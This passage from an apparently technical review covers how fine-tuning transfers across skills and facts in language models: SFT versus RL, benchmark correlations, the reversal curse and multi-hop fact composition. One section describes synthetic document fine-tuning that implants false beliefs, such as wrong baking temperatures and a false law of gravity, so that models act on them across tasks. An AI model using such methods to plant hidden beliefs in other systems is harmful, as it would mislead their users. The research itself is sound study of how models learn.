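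Transfer also depended on which model wrote the solutions. Supervised fine-tuning on the best mixture, with 90% of solutions from the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger Qwen model, transferred better than reinforcement learning itself. Supervised fine-tuning is still not a full substitute, because most of those solutions could only be produced after running reinforcement learning.

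Format problems also affect these averages. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing scores about 10%, the model scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after reinforcement learning and 1.1% after fine-tuning on the larger model's solutions. Lost knowledge can't explain the 1.1%, because a model that knew none of the answers would still score about 10% by guessing.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) suggests another cause of poor transfer. In two games, fine-tuned models at first followed reworded instructions, then rapidly lost this ability as training continued. The paper attributes the loss to training on a single fixed prompt, which can make a model's moves depend on the prompt's exact wording.

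Reinforcement learning does not guarantee transfer either. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics raised accuracy by 1.74 points in mathematics and lowered it by 0.31 points in other domains, with the gap widening during training.

### How far does a solved problem help?

Most of these studies compare whole domains, which can differ in many ways. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed one feature at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 programming problems and tested it on four other sets of 64, each having less in common with the training problems than the set before.

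Models that train for longer usually do better on both the training problems and new ones, so the researchers compared model versions from each method that solved about 60% of the training problems.

| Test problems | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training problems, in Python | 26% | 61% | 60% |
| The same problems, in C++ | 24% | 41% | 54% |
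| The same computation with a new story | 29% | 31% | 38% |
| A different problem of the same type | 24% | 19% | 33% |
| An unrelated programming problem | 22% | 22% | 35% |

Supervised fine-tuning helped the model solve the same problems in another programming language, but hardly helped when the story in each problem changed. The model had apparently learned to recognise the original wording. After supervised fine-tuning, 17.6% of its C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions instead lowered the rate to 6.8%, so imitating someone else's Python seems to have caused many of the failures.

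Zhang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is more efficient than supervised fine-tuning at turning memorised problems into better performance on similar ones. Using the unrelated problems as a control for general improvement suggests a different reading. Reinforcement learning raised the score on them by 13 points, and supervised fine-tuning left it unchanged. Subtracting these changes leaves each method with a 17-point gain in C++ and almost no gain on the problems with a new story.

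By this calculation, reinforcement learning mainly made the model better at programming overall. The model did generalise, since the unrelated problems were new to it, but this doesn't show that solving one problem helped especially with closely related ones. The figures are rough because each set has only 64 problems. With 256 training problems, the two methods performed about equally well on the most distant tests, although reinforcement learning still did better in C++.

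The researchers also tried putting a solved problem in the prompt instead of training on it. When the solved problem used the same underlying computation, the model solved 63% of the problems with a new story. When it was a different problem of the same type, the model solved only 17%, fewer than with no example. The model could reuse a solution but could not adapt its method to a new problem.

### What makes two skills close?

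Shared subject matter is not always the best predictor of whether training on one task improves another. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on four tasks in materials science. In two, the answer was a number, either a material's band gap (the energy an electron needs to start conducting) or its dielectric constant (how strongly it responds to an electric field). In the other two, classifying crystals and completing facts about materials, the answer was a label or a name.

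Training on one numerical task improved answers on another. After fine-tuning on band gaps, GPT-4.1's typical error on dielectric constants fell from 16 to 7.9, and Llama-3-70B's fell from 14 to 10. Training on dielectric constants themselves reduced the best models' error much further, to about 2. Training on numerical tasks did little to improve answers on the other two tasks, and training on those two rarely improved numerical answers. Models trained on band gaps classified 13% to 35% of crystals correctly, about the same as before training.

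Venugopal and colleagues suggest that the numerical tasks rely on the same knowledge of how composition affects a material's properties. But the model may have learned only what range of numbers to give. Band gaps are small numbers, so a model trained on them might stop making very large guesses about dielectric constants, which would reduce its error even if it had learned nothing new about materials. Training a copy of the model on small numbers from an unrelated field would test this.

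A more direct measure of closeness comes from the training process. A gradient is a list of the small parameter changes that would alter the model's error on a task most quickly. If a model takes a small training step of size η on task A, then

change in error on B ≈ −η × (gradient for A · gradient for B)

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so a step that reduces the error on A also reduces it on B. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the similarity between gradients to help decide which of six domains to train on next. This raised average accuracy by up to 2.8 points compared with choosing domains only by how fast the model was currently learning in each.

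Transfer in their experiments was uneven. Training on questions about tables improved simulation tasks by 14.6 points, while training on the same amount of mathematics improved them by 5.0 points. Mathematics was among the least useful domains for improving the others. In the four-domain experiment described above, mathematics training also raised the science score less than any other kind of training did, even though every domain raised the mathematics score. Transfer from A to B can therefore be very different from transfer from B to A. A correlation between two tests cannot show this difference because it is the same in both directions.

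A model's hidden states give some support for grouping tasks by the reasoning they need. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes to recognise hidden states that lead Llama 3.1 8B to a correct answer. When they applied a probe to a different task, the average AUC was 0.71 if the two tasks needed the same type of reasoning and 0.65 if they didn't. Nearly all the tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, so benchmark family cannot explain the difference. But the probes measure similarity between tasks, so they don't show whether training on one task improves answers to another.

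### Do gains on outside tests go together?

If training gives a model a general grasp of a skill, its scores on several tests of that skill that it wasn't trained on should improve together. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, looked for this pattern in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM models on up to 128 examples from either the MNLI or the SNLI dataset, and tested each model repeatedly during training on that dataset and seven others.

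All these scores tend to rise as the model gets better at the training task, so a plain correlation would mostly reflect that shared improvement. To remove it, Boglioni and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts each outside score from the score on the training dataset. They then calculated how far the actual score was from the prediction:

residual = actual outside score − score predicted by the curve

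Suppose a model that scores 80% on MNLI usually scores 65% on an outside test. If it scores 68% instead at some point in training, the residual is +3 points. The partial correlation between two outside tests is the correlation between their residuals during training. A positive value means that when a model does better on one test than its MNLI score predicts, it tends to do so on the other too.

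The results followed no consistent pattern across models. For models trained on MNLI, the partial correlation between RTE and PAWS was −0.99 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2, +0.29 in the 32-billion-parameter version and +0.56 in SmolLM. Changing the training data could also reverse the sign, and larger models did not show stronger correlations.

The published tables show some regularities, though. HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on simple shortcuts, correlated positively with RTE in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and training dataset, and with ANLI, another deliberately difficult test, also in 15 of 16. One or two of the 15 pairs of tests might look this consistent by luck, but the results still agree more than the paper's conclusion suggests.

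Noise may explain much of the inconsistency. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%. Changes in scores this close to chance are mostly noise, so they need not match changes on other test sets. Scores at neighbouring points in training are also closely related, so a correlation as extreme as −0.99 may reflect a gradual trend in each score rather than many independent changes.

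The weak partial correlations show that success on one outside test is poor evidence of success on another, even when both test the same skill. This supports Wu and colleagues' suspicion that generalisation is patchy, at least for models fine-tuned on very few examples. But the weak correlations do not mean that training failed to transfer, because the calculation removes shared improvements such as the rise on MNLI after training on SNLI.

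### Which rankings survive fine-tuning?

Developers who choose pretraining data by comparing small models before fine-tuning assume the best data at that stage is still the best afterwards. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, then fine-tuned them all in the same way. They tested the models on 20 benchmarks.

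Averaged across benchmarks, the correlation between the nine scores before fine-tuning and the nine after it was about 0.5 for the smaller models and 0.6 for the larger ones. Rankings on science and commonsense benchmarks stayed fairly stable, with average correlations above 0.5 at both sizes. Rankings on WiC, which tests word meanings, and MultiRC, a reading test, were much less stable. For the smaller models, the correlations were negative on WinoGrande and MNLI.

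The experiment also tests more cleanly whether benchmarks grouped under the same skill are related. Models of the same size differed only in their pretraining data, so a correlation between two benchmarks shows whether the same data helped with both. Among science benchmarks, the average correlation before fine-tuning was 0.24 for the smaller models and 0.50 for the larger ones. Commonsense benchmarks had negative average correlations at both sizes, so data that raised scores on one often lowered them on another.

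These figures are uncertain because each correlation is based on nine mixtures, so it would have to exceed about 0.67 to reach the usual threshold for significance. Small models also score close to chance on several of the benchmarks. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from differences in model size. With size held constant, benchmarks with the same subject label often did not agree.

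### The missing evidence from frontier models

Nearly all these experiments used open models with 240 million to 32 billion parameters, and many used Qwen models, whose mathematics scores seem unusually easy to raise. The main exception is the materials study, which included Llama-3-70B and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but it covered four narrow tasks, and OpenAI's current models are far stronger. None of the experiments used reinforcement learning on a frontier model.

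We can't safely extrapolate these results to larger models. Ren and colleagues found broader transfer in a 14-billion-parameter model than in an 8-billion-parameter one, and Fan, Paparas and colleagues found that science benchmarks agreed more closely in their larger models. But Boglioni and colleagues found no such trend up to 32 billion parameters. Frontier models have also been trained on so many skills that training in one domain may have little left to improve in another. Alternatively, their broad training may make each new skill easier to reuse.

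The most informative experiment would be to take a frontier model partway through post-training, continue training with and without the data for one domain, and compare the two versions on tests from several benchmark families. Only the developers can run this experiment. Outside researchers can't infer its result from released models, because developers usually train on many domains together.

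## Does a newly learned fact spread to questions that depend on it?

Facts are easier to study than skills because researchers can invent a fact that isn't in any model's training data. They train a model on it, check that the model can repeat it, and then ask questions whose answers depend on it. This tests knowledge propagation directly. Score correlations can't test it because each score combines hundreds of mostly unrelated questions, and outside researchers rarely know which of the relevant facts were in a model's training data, or in what form.

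Suppose a model trains on the sentence "Ilse Varnholt is the director of the Corvane Museum", about an invented person and an invented museum. Four questions could then test how far the fact has spread:

| Test | Question | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which museum does Ilse Varnholt run? | Recognise the fact in other words |
| Another format | True or false: Ilse Varnholt is in charge of the Corvane Museum. | Use the fact in a different task |
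| Reversal | Who is the director of the Corvane Museum? | Get from the museum to the person |
| Second fact | In which city does Ilse Varnholt work? | Combine the fact with another, that the museum is in Turin |

Early results on the last two tests were poor. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which models that had learned "A is B" could not name A when asked about B. Roi Cohen and colleagues studied ripple effects, the changes to other facts that should follow when researchers edit one fact in a model. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* that models could recall the edited facts but failed to use them in multi-step reasoning. In 2024 other groups found that models often knew two facts separately but could not combine them. Later experiments suggest that these failures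 have different causes and that better training removes some of them.

### Rewording and changes of format

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, wrote biographies of 10,000 invented people, each with six sentences in the same order. They also wrote questions and answers about half of the people. They trained one copy of Llama-3.2-3B on all the biographies and then on the questions and answers, and another copy on both together. They then tested both models with questions about the other 5,000 people, who had appeared only in the biographies.

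| Question about | Biographies first, then questions | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| Average | 35.9% | 74.7% |

Both copies could still complete at least 97% of the biographical statements, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference. The order of the sentences may explain it. In a biography, the employer comes after four other details, and the model can learn to predict it from all of them, whereas a question gives only the person's name. Training on both forms together seems to teach the model to find the employer from the name alone. Blood type is an exception to the downward trend, probably because there are few blood types to guess from. In an earlier experiment, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found an even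 larger contrast, 9.7% against 88.6%.

The kind of training exercise also matters. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 126 facts about events of 2024, such as the Olympic Games and the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. They trained a separate copy of each model on each of four exercises: answering questions, filling gaps in sentences, translating French sentences into English, and converting text into JSON, a structured data format. They then tested each fact with a direct question, worded differently from the training question, and a broader question that required the model to apply the fact. The table gives the averages of their published scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash and four small open models.

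| Training exercise | Direct questions | Broader questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 53% | 24% |
| Filling gaps | 34% | 15% |
| Converting to JSON | 20% | 16% |
| Translating | 16% | 12% |

The paper's own averages for direct questions differ slightly: 48% for question answering, 32% for gap-filling, 20% for JSON and 17% for translation. Its abstract gives 48% for question answering and gap-filling together, which doesn't match the text. Most models answered 5% to 10% of the direct questions before any training, so they learned very little from translation.

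Jan and colleagues attribute the differences to how deeply each exercise makes a model engage with the content. A simpler explanation is that in translation and JSON conversion, the prompt already contains the fact, so the model can produce the right output by copying it, without storing it. In question answering and gap-filling, the model has to supply the missing piece from its parameters.

The fall from 53% to 24% is harder to interpret because the broader questions, written by people recruited online, may have been more difficult or required knowledge that the models lacked. Scores on the direct questions rose with model size, from 38% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 72% for the 72-billion-parameter version, but even the largest model did much worse on the broader questions.

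Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, controlled better for difficulty. They fine-tuned nearly 700 copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, Google's leading models of 2024, and kept only test questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts when the prompt contained the facts. Any failure after fine-tuning therefore came from how the model had learned or retrieved the facts.

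Their first experiment took the most obvious approach, training Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about the weather and sport of 2024, 40 times over. The model then answered only 11% of questions about the articles correctly. In the main experiments, they trained each model on between 20 and 4,000 facts, with about 10,000 characters of text per fact in every format. Question-and-answer pairs worked best on nearly every test, and Wikipedia-style articles were among the worst formats. Numbers were harder to learn than other details, and accuracy fell as the number of facts grew, even though the training text grew with it.

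Similarity between training and test explains only part of this pattern. Models trained on question-and-answer pairs were better at filling a gap in a Wikipedia-style article than models trained on such articles. But models did best on reasoning questions after training on worked reasoning that used the facts, and even then they did poorly. That training also left them worse at answering direct questions about the same facts.

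#### When the same fact appears in different tasks

These experiments add facts to a finished model, whereas Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, studied how models acquire facts in ordinary training. They used 105 versions of Ai2's OLMo-3-7B saved during training, and a similar series for its 32-billion-parameter counterpart. At each stage, they tested 230 well-known facts, such as the capital of France, in six tasks, including completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing from four options and judging whether a statement was true.

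If a model stored each fact in one place, a fact that it could use in one task should be available in every other task it had learned to do. Elhelo and colleagues predicted when that should happen:

expected stage = the later of (first stage at which the fact appears in any other task) and (first stage at which the model can do this task)

In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, the fact had not appeared in the new task by the expected stage. The figure for the larger model was 50.3%.

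These percentages probably exaggerate the separation, because Elhelo and colleagues counted a model as able to do a task once it reliably retrieved a quarter of the facts. The model could then still fail on most of the other facts because the task was new to it, and a fact it became able to retrieve slightly later still counts as a failure. A stricter standard for retrieval lowered the larger model's figure to 33.5%, though with fewer cases.

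Models generally failed more often to carry a fact over to another task when they could only recognise it than when they could produce it. Excluding true-or-false tests, 40% to 90% of the facts that a model could produce itself, for example in an open answer, also appeared on time in another task. For facts that it could only recognise, as in multiple choice, the range was 3% to 42%. Recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it, so some of this gap would exist even if the model stored every fact only once.

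Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the parts of a model that support a given fact in a given task. They trained a filter to find small groups of neurons and attention heads (components that move information between words) that the model needed only for that combination. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a group cut accuracy on its own combination by 29% to 89%. Accuracy for the same fact in other tasks, and for other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%. The result shows that models have some task-specific machinery for individual facts, but not how much of a fact's storage different tasks share, because the search favoured groups with no effect elsewhere.

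Written reasoning seems to draw on several of these groups, so a model that reasons in writing can apparently reach the same fact in more than one way. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off a task's own group for facts about the locations of landmarks cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned in writing first. Switching off another task's group cut accuracy by up to 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% with written reasoning.

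### The reversed question

A fair reversal test needs a fact that can be reversed. "Who is the director of the Corvane Museum?" has one answer, but "Which company has its head office in Turin?" has many. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that just swapping the two names can produce a question that the original fact doesn't answer.

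Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated Berglund's experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They trained the model on descriptions of fictional celebrities, with the name always first for some celebrities and in both orders for others. For celebrities whose names had always come first, the model then had to pick the name that matched a description from four options. Its accuracy was near zero, although guessing would give 25%. It always chose names that had ended sentences in training, even when they were wrong. The low score therefore reflects this learned bias as well as a failure to connect descriptions to names.

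Models reverse facts more easily when the facts belong to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues also built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the real words with nonsense words and trained the model on 2,200 short articles about them. This time, fine-tuning alone gave reversal scores above chance. Other statements in the articles may have helped. If a model has learned that birds include eagles, also learning that eagles have wings gives it more evidence that eagles are birds.

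In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined why some remedies for the reversal curse work. In one experiment, they trained a small model from scratch on about 19,800 facts in both directions and 200 in one direction only. With ordinary next-word training, the model almost never answered reversed questions about the 200 correctly, despite having seen so many examples of reversal. When they instead trained it to fill in hidden parts of each sentence, it answered 99.5% of these questions correctly. The same method raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on the fictional celebrities from near zero to 45.0%.

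When they repeated the training without ever hiding the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this check. Hiding the name makes the model predict "Ilse Varnholt" from "the director of the Corvane Museum", so the method works by giving the model practice in the reverse direction.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found no sign that this practice led the model to store the two directions as one piece of knowledge. A fact and its reverse had quite different internal representations. Given the step between the representations of two facts, a linear classifier could not tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. A more complicated link could still exist, but the simplest reading is that the model had stored the fact twice. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*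 (2026) reports another remedy, which keeps the training method unchanged and adds regularising examples to the data.

### Conclusions that need a second fact

Some second-fact questions are easy because of links between words. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, compared how Llama 3 models complete pairs of sentences, such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of". Before choosing a word, a model gives each candidate a raw score. Peng and colleagues found that for some pairs of sentences, one set of scores predicts the other:

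country scores ≈ *W* × city scores + *b*

*W* is a table of weights linking each city to each country, and *b* is a fixed adjustment. Both were fitted to half of 10,000 inputs and checked on the rest. When the fit was good and *W* linked cities to the right countries, teaching a model that someone lived in a city also changed its answer about which country they lived in. When the fit was good but *W* linked a city to the wrong country, the model's answer shifted towards that wrong country. For example, a model that learned that someone lived in Indianapolis became more likely to place the person in India.

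Peng and colleagues traced this mainly to how models represent words. They found that a much simpler network using the same word representations composed facts about as well as the original model, but lost this ability when they paired cities with the wrong countries. So if a model learns that a company has moved to Turin and then gives its country as Italy, it may only be using the association between the words "Turin" and "Italy". Invented or obscure facts are a harder test, because there is no such association between, for example, an invented person and the city where she works. Associations between real words also vary in strength, and Peng and colleagues found only weak ones from chief executives to their companies.

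#### The Knowing-Using Gap

Dai and colleagues taught language models obscure facts from biomedical and academic databases, of which the models initially knew about 6% or less. One model learned, for example, that IGFBP3 is a gene expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. A two-step question then asked which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. Six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters each recalled at least 97% of the facts they were taught, but answered only 5% to 18% of the two-step questions correctly. Dai and colleagues call this difference between recalling facts and using them the Knowing-Using Gap.

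Some correct answers may have been marked wrong. Many genes are active in an embryo, so more than one drug could fit the example question. Models did much better (77% to 98%) when they had to find something two facts had in common, such as a protein that carries two different drugs. But this is a weaker test, because the model has usually already memorised the answer as part of each fact.

Dai and colleagues investigated why the model failed the two-step questions by copying its internal representation of the question's entity from one layer to another. Copying adds no information, so if the answer then becomes correct, the necessary information was already in the model but at the wrong layer. The table shows accuracy on two-step biomedical questions.

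| Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning | After copying an unrelated fact's representation | After copying the entity's own representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

Copying into the middle layers helped most, whether the copy came from an earlier or a later layer. Dai and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning stores new facts in layers where the model can recall them, but that the facts often fail to reach the middle layers, where the model combines them. Once the model can recite a fact, its training error is close to zero, so nothing in training pushes the fact into the middle layers.

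The last column is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the layers that worked best. Copying an unrelated representation also helped a little, so part of the gain does not come from the fact itself. The models still got about half of the questions wrong, so facts in the wrong layers are only part of the problem. Larger models were hardly better at answering directly, but they gained much more from written reasoning.

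Dai and colleagues turned the diagnosis into a training method. Alongside the usual error, they penalised the distance between the entity's representation in a middle layer and in a later one:

penalty = |middle − later|² / |later|²

This nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth in two Llama models, without harming recall. Accuracy started so low that even the Qwen models still got most of the questions wrong.

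#### Practice at the second step

A smaller experiment tested more precisely when models can combine two facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on artificial facts. The model learned every fact individually, but the two-step questions in its training used only some of them. It could then answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already been the second step in a training question. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, however long training continued.

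In the museum example, the lower layers retrieve the Corvane Museum from Ilse Varnholt's name, and the upper layers then have to retrieve Turin from the museum. But when the model learns the museum's location as an isolated fact, the lower layers retrieve Turin, and the upper layers learn only to put that answer into words.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same layers twice, so that the second run can look up the second fact with the parameters that stored it. The model succeeded on every kind of two-step question they tested. Giving the upper layers extra training on single facts also improved results.

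Running the layers twice may not be enough when a model learns to predict every word in its training text, as real language models do. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models this way and asked them two-step questions whose middle entity had never appeared in a two-step example. Both a standard model and one that repeated its layers answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then designed a model that passes the middle entity to its second run through the layers as if it were a word in the text. Two of its three versions were almost perfect when trained only on the answers. With training on every word, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the models could still recall both facts.

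More training data may help. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) concludes that models can learn to combine facts without writing out the steps, but only with a great deal of training data.

### False facts in synthetic documents

The best evidence that new facts can spread widely comes from synthetic document fine-tuning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) chose false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each fact, they had a language model write 40,000 varied documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

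They tested 24 false facts using tasks that depended on a fact without mentioning it. For the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The trained models usually answered as if the false fact were true. One that had learned a false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Training on varied documents worked better than training on paraphrases of one description.

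These results show that the model uses a new fact widely, but not that it worked out every consequence for itself. The documents were based on a description several paragraphs long, which included supporting details and possible implications. There were 40,000 documents, so some probably discussed hot ovens or bakery safety directly.

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with AlphaEdit, which changes selected parameters to replace one fact with another. AlphaEdit could often implant one aspect of a false fact, but the edited model's answers were inconsistent, as in the early experiments on ripple effects. Synthetic documents worked less well for claims that contradicted basic science. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

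#### Do neighbouring beliefs change?

The blog post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes a similar experiment with smaller Llama 3 models. A probe used the models' internal states to estimate the probability they assigned to each statement being true. The related statements would be more likely, but not certain, if the false fact were true. For instance, if a new dwarf planet had been discovered, schools would be more likely to have updated their science lessons. The table shows the change in the estimated probability after training.

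| False fact | 3B model: the fact | 3B: related statements | 8B model: the fact | 8B: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Discovery of a new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| The results of calculations depend on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

Related statements became more probable for the smaller model in all three cases, but for the larger model in only one. The smaller model's probabilities for statements about unrelated subjects also changed, so part of its change on related statements may come from a general shift rather than from the new fact spreading. Each figure for related statements averages only 20 statements, and some of those depended only weakly on the new fact. For example, the claim about the new dwarf planet could be true even if schools had not changed their lessons.

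*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports a more limited effect. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed models' attitudes on directly related questions but not on distant ones, and did not change how the models carried out other tasks. Training on conversations that expressed political views did affect a later task, which tested for gender bias. The synthetic documents were meant to shift attitudes, which may explain some of the difference from Slocum and colleagues' results. A model can use a baking temperature directly in its code, but it is less clear how a critical account of factory farming should change what the model does.

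### Facts in the prompt

Models usually make better use of facts in the prompt than of facts learned through fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues put the whole set of fictional celebrities in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt, and the model answered the reversed questions almost perfectly. It also did better on simple logical deductions when the facts were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. The prompt contained thousands of statements, so the model still had to find the relevant one, whereas a short prompt with only the necessary facts would have given it a strong hint.

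That kind of hint may have affected Zhao and colleagues' reasoning tests. One of them asks how many members of parliament a high commissioner to Australia might realistically aim to meet in four years. The relevant fact is that a fictional commissioner met 107. Its relevance is obvious when it appears in the prompt. A fine-tuned model gets no such cue, so it may remember the fact but not mention it.

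Putting facts in the prompt has a limited advantage. In Lampinen and colleagues' hierarchy of categories, it hardly helped when the model knew only one fact about a category and had to infer everything else. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026), which tests reasoning with facts that contradict what a model has already learned, reports that new facts worked better when placed after the question than before it. Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive prompt could make a model use a false fact in many tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. It usually kept facts learned from synthetic documents when challenged in the same way.

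Language models struggle to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step, even when both facts are in the prompt. Poor storage of facts during training can't explain this failure. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models must give a person's birth year immediately, without naming the other person they have to find it through. When the answer took one step, every model scored at least 99%. When it took two, only models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

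### Which failures does better training remove?

Failures on paraphrases and new formats come largely from how a model is trained. The same 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered either 36% or 75% of the questions about invented people, depending on the order of its training material. The reversal curse also depends on how a model is trained, but overcoming it requires training in the reverse direction.

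A developer can create that practice automatically. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model read the training data and write paraphrases, reversals and conclusions that linked different documents, then added these to the fine-tuning set. This raised the reversal score for the fictional celebrities from near zero to almost the level reached when the facts were in the prompt, and on many other tests it worked better than putting the facts in the prompt. The facts still don't spread by themselves, because a model has to work out their consequences before training, and nobody can list every consequence in advance.

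Across different setups, models most persistently fail to combine facts without writing out the steps. This failure appears after fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs, in models trained from scratch, and when the facts are in the prompt. Special designs and extra practice reduce it in small experiments. For ordinary models, the most practical remedy is to write out the steps, which today's reasoning models do routinely. The largest models tested were Gemini 1.5 Pro and open models with about 70 billion parameters, all from 2024, so current models may fail less often.

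These results support Wu and colleagues' remark about limited knowledge propagation better than their correlations do, at least for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Like multiple-choice practice, trouble using a fact in a new format could contribute to a family effect. A failure to combine facts has no such obvious connection to the correlations. MMLU's history and chemistry questions depend on almost entirely different facts, so scores on the two could correlate strongly across models whether or not those models can combine facts.

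## What do the results say about how general current models are?

Transfer in small models is uneven, yet the leading models improve on almost every test at once. Epoch AI found a single general factor in these scores and offers two possible explanations.

### Deep and contingent worlds

In what Epoch calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which raises every score. In a "contingent" world, skills are separate and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together, because customers want models that can do many things and so developers spend money on improving every skill.

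The history of AI includes both narrow and more general systems. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict web text, but they outperformed specialised programs at many language tasks.

Benchmark correlations look much the same in either world, because each new release beats the previous one at nearly everything whether its developer raised one ability or made fifty separate improvements. Epoch's author leans slightly towards the contingent world because of the "Claudiness" component. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The author gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training material, such as simulated tasks for particular industries. But developers might buy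 this material even if training on it also improved performance on other tasks.

Newer models are uneven in a similar way. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index for different subjects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra was still ahead overall, by 166 to 164. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 new tasks from 11 professional domains. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall but was weak at software engineering. A difference of a few index points could be noise, but finding the same weakness in a newer model on new tasks makes that less likely.

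An Epoch article proposes distinguishing the two worlds by finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. They should in a deep world, but the correlation should be much weaker in a contingent world, where no developer has paid for that skill. The test is difficult to apply because outsiders don't know what models trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks also attract more attention when leading models fail them, so the well-known unusual tests are a biased sample.

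Epoch AI has since built a benchmark close to this test, *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), in which a model has to pick the best next move in 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch keeps the game's name secret so that developers can't prepare for it. According to Epoch's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), models have improved at these puzzles even though developers probably did not train them on the game in post-training. This counts against the strictest version of the contingent world, in which nothing improves unless developers deliberately work on it. But the game is well known, so pretraining text probably discusses it, and practice on chess or other puzzles may also help.

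### What each world predicts for the family gap

The four-part score from "What can a correlation across models show about transfer within a model?" leads to different predictions for the two worlds. In the invented figures below, noise accounts for 0.20 of the variance in every row. In the deep world, general ability accounts for the other 0.80. In the contingent rows, developers' overall budgets account for 0.60 and their different priorities for 0.20.

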